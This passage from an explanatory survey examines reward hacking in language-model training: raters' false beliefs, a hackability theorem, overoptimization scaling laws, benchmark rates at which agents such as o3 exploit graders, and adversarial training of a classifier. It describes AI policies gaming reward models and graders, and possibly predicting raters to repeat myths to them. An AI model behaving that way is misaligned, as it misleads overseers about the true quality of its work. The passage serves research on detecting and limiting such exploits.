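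Searching with language models mainly requires computation. If each role in the rubric repair loop uses one model call and the judge uses one call per criterion, repairing 2,000 rubrics for seven full rounds takes around 180,000 calls. Grading 40,000 answers during training, roughly half of one run by Lyu and colleagues, takes about the same number.

Redesign takes more work and can limit what the agent learns. Wang and colleagues write that an expert needs hours to build one computer-use task by hand. At two hours each, their 32,112 tasks would have taken one person about 32 years of full-time work, so they used agents to build them. Decoupled approval needs a lot of human feedback. MONA limits the agent to plans whose value the overseer can recognise, so the agent may never learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand.

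### When the rater believes something false

Ray could fix a grader by changing its code, but a rater's false belief can't be fixed that way. Suppose the prompt is "Can lightning strike the same place twice?" and 70% of raters prefer an answer that repeats the myth that it can't. Under the usual formula, a reward model fitted to their choices scores the myth about 0.85 points above the correct answer. Giving raters more time doesn't help if they see no reason to check, and a lie detector may find nothing if the policy has learned the myth as a fact.

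None of the three depths deals well with a false belief that the rater holds. A developer can ban a myth only after recognising it as one. An automated attacker might write the false answer, but a quality judge that shares the belief won't confirm the defect. Decoupled approval prevents interference with the rater's opinion, but it doesn't correct an opinion that is already wrong.

The developer can still stop this exploit from earning a higher reward by changing what raters believe. If raters have to read a reliable source first and the share who choose the myth falls to 45%, the reward model scores it about 0.2 points below the truth. But some raters will still believe the myth, and if raters write their own prompts, the wording may reveal which ones do, so the policy can learn to repeat the myth only to them. The developer also has to know that the belief is false, because if the developer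 shares it, nobody will notice that raters prefer the myth to the truth.

### A limit on every imperfect rater

A rater could be imperfect and still safe if a higher score never came with lower true quality. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward, such as a rater's score, *hackable* if there are two policies where the proxy favours one and the true reward favours the other. They proved that if every stochastic policy is allowed, meaning every way of spreading probability over answers, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

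Three answers to a hard question show why the condition is so strict:

| Answer | True quality | Rater's score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0.6 | 0 |
| Confident falsehood | 0 | 0 |

This rater never scores a worse answer above a better one. Its only fault is that it gives "I don't know" and a false answer the same score. But it gives an average score of 0 to a policy that always says "I don't know" and 0.2 to one that guesses and is right 20% of the time. Their true quality is 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. Training on this rater's scores would therefore move a policy from admitting ignorance to guessing.

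The same thing can happen starting from any policy that sometimes gives each of the three answers. If the policy says "I don't know" 5 percentage points less often, gives the correct answer 1 point more often and the falsehood 4 points more often, its score rises by 0.01 and its true quality falls by 0.02. A developer can shrink this gap by giving "I don't know" a score of 0.3. Guessing then lowers the expected score on questions the policy gets right less than 30% of the time, but still raises it on those it gets right between 30% and 60% of the time, where admitting ignorance is better. Only a score of exactly 0.6 closes the gap, and to set it the developer must know the true value of an honest admission.

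With a score of 0.5, guessing can lower true quality by at most 0.1, yet the pair still counts as hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive for this kind of reason, and Skalse and colleagues concede that it is arguably too strict. They also point out that a hackable reward doesn't guarantee hacking, since training may never move between the two policies. So a developer can remove a particular exploit, in the sense that it earns no more than honesty, even though the theorem implies that some other pair of policies remains in the wrong order.

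Restricting the set of policies avoids the theorem because the harmful comparison needed a mixture. If the developer can choose only among a policy that is always correct, one that always says "I don't know" and one that always states the falsehood, the rater in the table never prefers the worse of any two. Skalse and colleagues proved that some imperfect but unhackable reward exists for any finite set of policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the policies' behaviour not all lie on one line. Three fixed answers are enough, but two are not, because a rater that scores two answers differently ranks them either correctly or backwards.

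Milder restrictions don't help. The theorem still holds if the developer considers only policies that score close to the maximum, or only those that nearly always give the same answer, because small adjustments in every direction remain possible. Similarly, a KL penalty limits how far the policy can move but doesn't correct the wrong orderings within that range. The theorem doesn't strictly cover real language models, because they can't produce every possible distribution over texts. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of policy sets that are limited in a similar way, and an unhackable proxy exists for only one of them. But a model that can shift probability between three answers to one question still has the problem shown in the table.

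A developer could get the protection of a finite set by training several policies without the rater's score and using the score only to pick one. The chosen policy can be no better than the best candidate, so the developer gives up whatever the policy would have learned from further training on the score. The finite-set result guarantees only that a safe imperfect rater exists, so the developer's own rater may still pick the wrong policy.

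## How long does a raised cost hold as training and models grow?

If nearly every imperfect rater favours some worse policy over a better one, a developer needs to know how far training can go before true quality starts to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this limit in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. *Overoptimization* means raising a learned score so far that the quality it is meant to measure gets worse.

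"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The paper trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, optimised a policy against each one, and checked the results with the gold model.

The experiments used two optimisation methods. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt and the one with the highest reward-model score is kept, which leaves the policy unchanged. The other method was ordinary reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty in most runs.

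One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked a description of a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. From 30,000 answers, it picked a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge. Results on single prompts are erratic, but as the number of answers grew, the gold score averaged over many prompts rose smoothly and then fell.

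### Where the peak lies

Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and *R* the average gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

best-of-n: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

Here *a* and *b* are fitted constants (*b* is not the penalty coefficient from earlier). Roughly, *a* measures how fast quality improves at first, and *b* measures how fast exploitation reduces that improvement.

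For best-of-n, the slope of the gain *R* is *a* − 2*bd*, so *R* peaks at distance *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it equals *a*²/(4*b*), and falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is *a* − *b* ln *d* − *b*, so *R* peaks at ln *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, where it equals *bd*, and falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

With illustrative constants *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = 2, a KL divergence of 4. Best-of-n has a divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the developer reaches the peak by picking the best of about 150 answers per prompt. A better reward model that halves *b* moves the peak to *d* = 4 and doubles the gain there. Reaching that peak would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so in practice the developer would never see the decline.

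The decline is easier to reach with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that *a* hardly depended on the reward model's size, while *b* fell as the reward model grew. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in line with the steps. Suppose *a* = 1 and the weaker reward model's peak comes at step 300:

| | Weaker reward model (*b* = 0.5) | Better reward model (*b* = 0.4) |
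|---|---|---|
| Step at the peak | 300 | 495 |
| Gain at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| Step at which the gain is gone | 815 | 1,345 |

The better reward model gives 195 more useful steps and a higher peak. But the curve eventually turns down for any positive *b*, so a developer who keeps training still loses the whole gain. The formulas are fits to data and don't prove that a decline must happen. However, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that other researchers have shown the rise and fall to be inevitable for a broad class of best-of-n and related methods.

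Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that drift away from those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length will keep rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Random errors alone wouldn't produce the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as the true score, true quality rises only half as much as the reward model's score, but it still rises.

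Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh ratings as the policy changes. If *a* and *b* stay the same in every round, splitting the distance into *k* equal rounds adds *bd* ln *k* to the gain, which then peaks at *k* times the original distance. Gao and colleagues doubted that this holds for large *k*. The result also assumes that the fresh ratings are sound, but raters fooled by a trick in the first round may well be fooled again in later rounds.

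### What later work confirmed and revised

Training without a reward model doesn't avoid the decline. Direct preference optimisation, the method that kept Cundy and Gleave's policies more honest, trains the policy directly on labelled pairs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested it and two variants on summarising Reddit posts, using GPT-4 to compare the summaries with ones written by people. The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved away from their starting point. Policies only loosely constrained to stay near it often did best after a quarter of the data. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results, though a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well.

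Gao and colleagues found that more rating data helped and that fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were nearly useless, but they could say little else about the effect of data amount. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied this effect using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the peak gain grows roughly with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model tested, ln *M* fitted almost as well.

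The returns from more comparisons shrink fast. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons, doubling it would mean raising *M* to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues also recommend letting the allowed KL divergence grow with ln *M*, so a hundred times as many comparisons would justify about 4.6 more units of divergence. Allowing less than this wastes some of the data, and allowing more risks overoptimization.

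Aouad and colleagues reweighted or selected from answers that a fixed policy had already written, and they leave tests with human raters and real policy training to later work. Their labels came from the gold model, with a third flipped at random in some runs, so the errors were never systematic. If human raters shared a false belief, more comparisons would teach the reward model that belief more accurately. Gao and colleagues note the same gap in their own experiments, which did not include labellers who pick an answer that only seems to be what they want.

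### More capable policies

Whether larger policies wear down a defence faster depends on what else grows with them. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes against the same reward model, and both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues found that larger models overoptimised less. Their smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised almost at once and relied more on length. Their method has no separate reward model, so using a larger model also improves how answers are judged.

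Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found the opposite in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents of very different sizes, none of them language models, on nine flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, a COVID outbreak and blood sugar control, and in an Atari game. In five of the nine cases, more capable agents scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the true one, and in four of those the true reward dropped abruptly.

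In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small policies steered a car from a ramp onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Policies above a certain size kept the car stopped on the ramp. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

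The equations for an exploit's spread suggest one reason for such jumps. Suppose honest attempts pass 35% of the time, and a difficult exploit passes whenever the policy carries it out correctly. A policy that manages this 30% of the time has *D* = −0.05 and ends up honest, but at 40%, *D* is +0.05 and the policy ends up exploiting nearly always, given enough training. But if the same growth in skill raises honest success to 45%, *D* stays negative. Something like this may have happened in the Atari game, where Pan and colleagues rewarded staying alive without shooting. Larger agents flew better, and their true score generally rose.

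For language models, the closest comparison is in Thaman's benchmark, which offers agents shortcuts on tasks with files and tools. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mostly on example answers and R1-Zero's on reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%).

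The two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, and Thaman calls it observational. Among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, too, those that rely more on reinforcement learning for reasoning tend to exploit more. General ability doesn't explain the pattern, since Claude Opus 4.5 completed the most tasks of the 13 models (88.5%) without any exploits on the standard versions, while OpenAI's o3 completed 87.9% and exploited in 11.8%.

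The percentages for individual task families need caution. V3's listed rates in the four families run from 0.4% to 0.8%, but the design gives about 60 scored steps per model in each family, so a single exploit would already be 1.7%. Some weighting may explain this, but the gap between the two models is far too wide to depend on it.

Thaman also found that making exploits harder, by protecting the grader's files, restricting access and enforcing strict output formats, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). The models had finished training before these barriers were added, and Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models find subtler exploits.

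### Robustness in human minutes

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured a language model's robustness by how long people needed to beat it, as Mark Dowd did for browser defences. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which a character gets hurt. Contractors then looked for examples with injuries that the classifier would let through, and the researchers added them to its training data. The last group of contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier and suggested replacements.

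| Average time to find one failure | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time attackers needed to break the classifier without the tool, from 20 minutes to 44, though the 44 is a loose estimate (31 to 67). The tool could offset most of that increase. Attackers who had it broke the adversarially trained classifier in 26 minutes, only six minutes longer than attackers without it had needed for the original.

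Examples that fooled the final classifier nearly always fooled the earlier versions too, so training had removed the easier failures and left the harder ones. The failures that contractors still found tended to be borderline, such as a character who turns out to be in the afterlife. When the researchers attacked the classifier with the same tool, they found more obvious injuries, partly because they tried different tactics. The time to failure therefore depends on who is attacking as well as on the classifier.

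The time contractors need to find a failure is even weaker evidence of how long an automated optimizer would take. A contractor who finds one failure starts the next search almost from scratch, whereas a policy update makes a rewarded exploit more likely in the next batch. The difficulty of the first success therefore matters less for the optimizer. Contractors also search deliberately, using what they know about language, while a policy without a model of its rater can find exploits only by sampling. Such a policy could take much longer than contractors to find its first exploit, or almost no time if the exploit resembles something it often writes anyway.

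At best, doubling the effort needed to find an exploit would halve its exposure. The exploit would then take hold after about twice as many steps, according to the relationship Lyu and colleagues found. A developer who doubles the number of answers per step cancels this delay. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment offers no direct comparison, because they tried and failed to fine-tune a language model as an automated attacker, and nobody trained a policy against the classifier.

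### A system that searches for flaws

Some writers on AI alignment think that measuring a defence in minutes or training steps sets too low a standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) contrasts ordinary paranoia, which means imagining attacks and adding a defence against each, with security mindset, which means starting from an argument for why the system is safe. That argument should make as few assumptions as possible, so that safety doesn't depend on having imagined the right attack. His related *non-adversarial principle* holds that developers shouldn't build an AI that looks for ways around its safeguards and then rely on the safeguards to stop it. On this view, if only a strict rater keeps a policy from exploiting its reward, the design has failed even while the rater succeeds.

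The argument is strongest for a policy that can predict its rater's judgments. Every delay measured above comes from optimisation that finds exploits by chance. If a policy predicts that a certain exploit will pass, it might go from writing it once in a million answers to once in ten, and a developer's estimate of its exposure would be too low by a factor of 100,000. Gao and colleagues similarly warn that their formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs were too weak to do. Højmark and colleagues measured growing attention to the grader in o3 checkpoints, which suggests that training can move a policy in this direction.

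A defender of preference training can reply, as Turner does, that most policies aren't looking for reward, and that calling the update rule a search makes arithmetic sound like an opponent. The principle is also too broad if it condemns any reward with an exploitable gap, since Skalse and colleagues showed that nearly every imperfect reward has one. Yudkowsky's side can answer that the principle is still useful for deciding where to put effort, because it favors designs such as isolated graders and rule-based checks, where looking for a flaw gains nothing. But most requests to a chatbot don't allow such a design, and for them the realistic alternative to an imperfect rater is no preference training.

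### A run that ends in time

The opposing argument is that every training run ends, so it is enough to delay the decline until after the last step. In the illustrative table, a developer who uses the better reward model and stops at step 495 keeps a gain of 1.79, whatever would have happened at step 1,345. On this view, refusing to train on any exploitable reward would give up that gain to avoid a harm that stopping in time also avoids.

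Developers have several ways to stop training in time. In the runs by Gao and colleagues, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They caution that this may depend on their training settings. Aouad and colleagues suggest how far to let the policy move for a given amount of data. Miao and colleagues train a reward model that compresses each answer to the features that predict preference, and record where the starting policy's answers lie in that compressed space. Answers from overoptimised policies lie far outside this region. Miao and colleagues measure how serious the hacking is by the share of answers too far out to be plausible by chance, at a 1% threshold, and a developer can end the run when that share climbs.

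This signal catches exploits that look unusual to the reward model, so it might miss a falsehood written in the same style as the policy's normal answers. Without such a signal, finding the peak requires a measure of true quality, which Gao and colleagues had because they had defined it. Unless a developer with human raters has more reliable ratings to check against, the scores will keep rising after true quality has peaked and begun to fall.

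The peak is also a poor safety limit because it describes an average. At the peak, further improvement and further exploitation cancel out, so exploitation is already under way. Suppose training makes the answers to 99% of prompts 1 point better and turns the other 1% into dangerous advice, making each of those answers 20 points worse. The average rises by 0.79 points, so a developer watching the curve would keep training.

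Sampling more answers to look for the bad 1% helps only if failures are common enough to show up. Ziegler and colleagues tested their original classifier and its three successors on 100,033 ordinary story snippets, of which 2,447 contained injuries. Each version missed two or three of those 2,447, so the results didn't show that one successor took people twice as long to break as the original.

Stopping a run before an exploit spreads may also fail to protect the next model. Developers often train the next model on the last one's outputs, and Khalifa and colleagues showed that a few cheats in such data can be enough to start widespread cheating. An exploit that was still rare when one run ended can therefore be common early in the next. A developer who relies on delay has to filter those outputs as well as stop on time, and can filter out only exploits that a person or a detector recognises.
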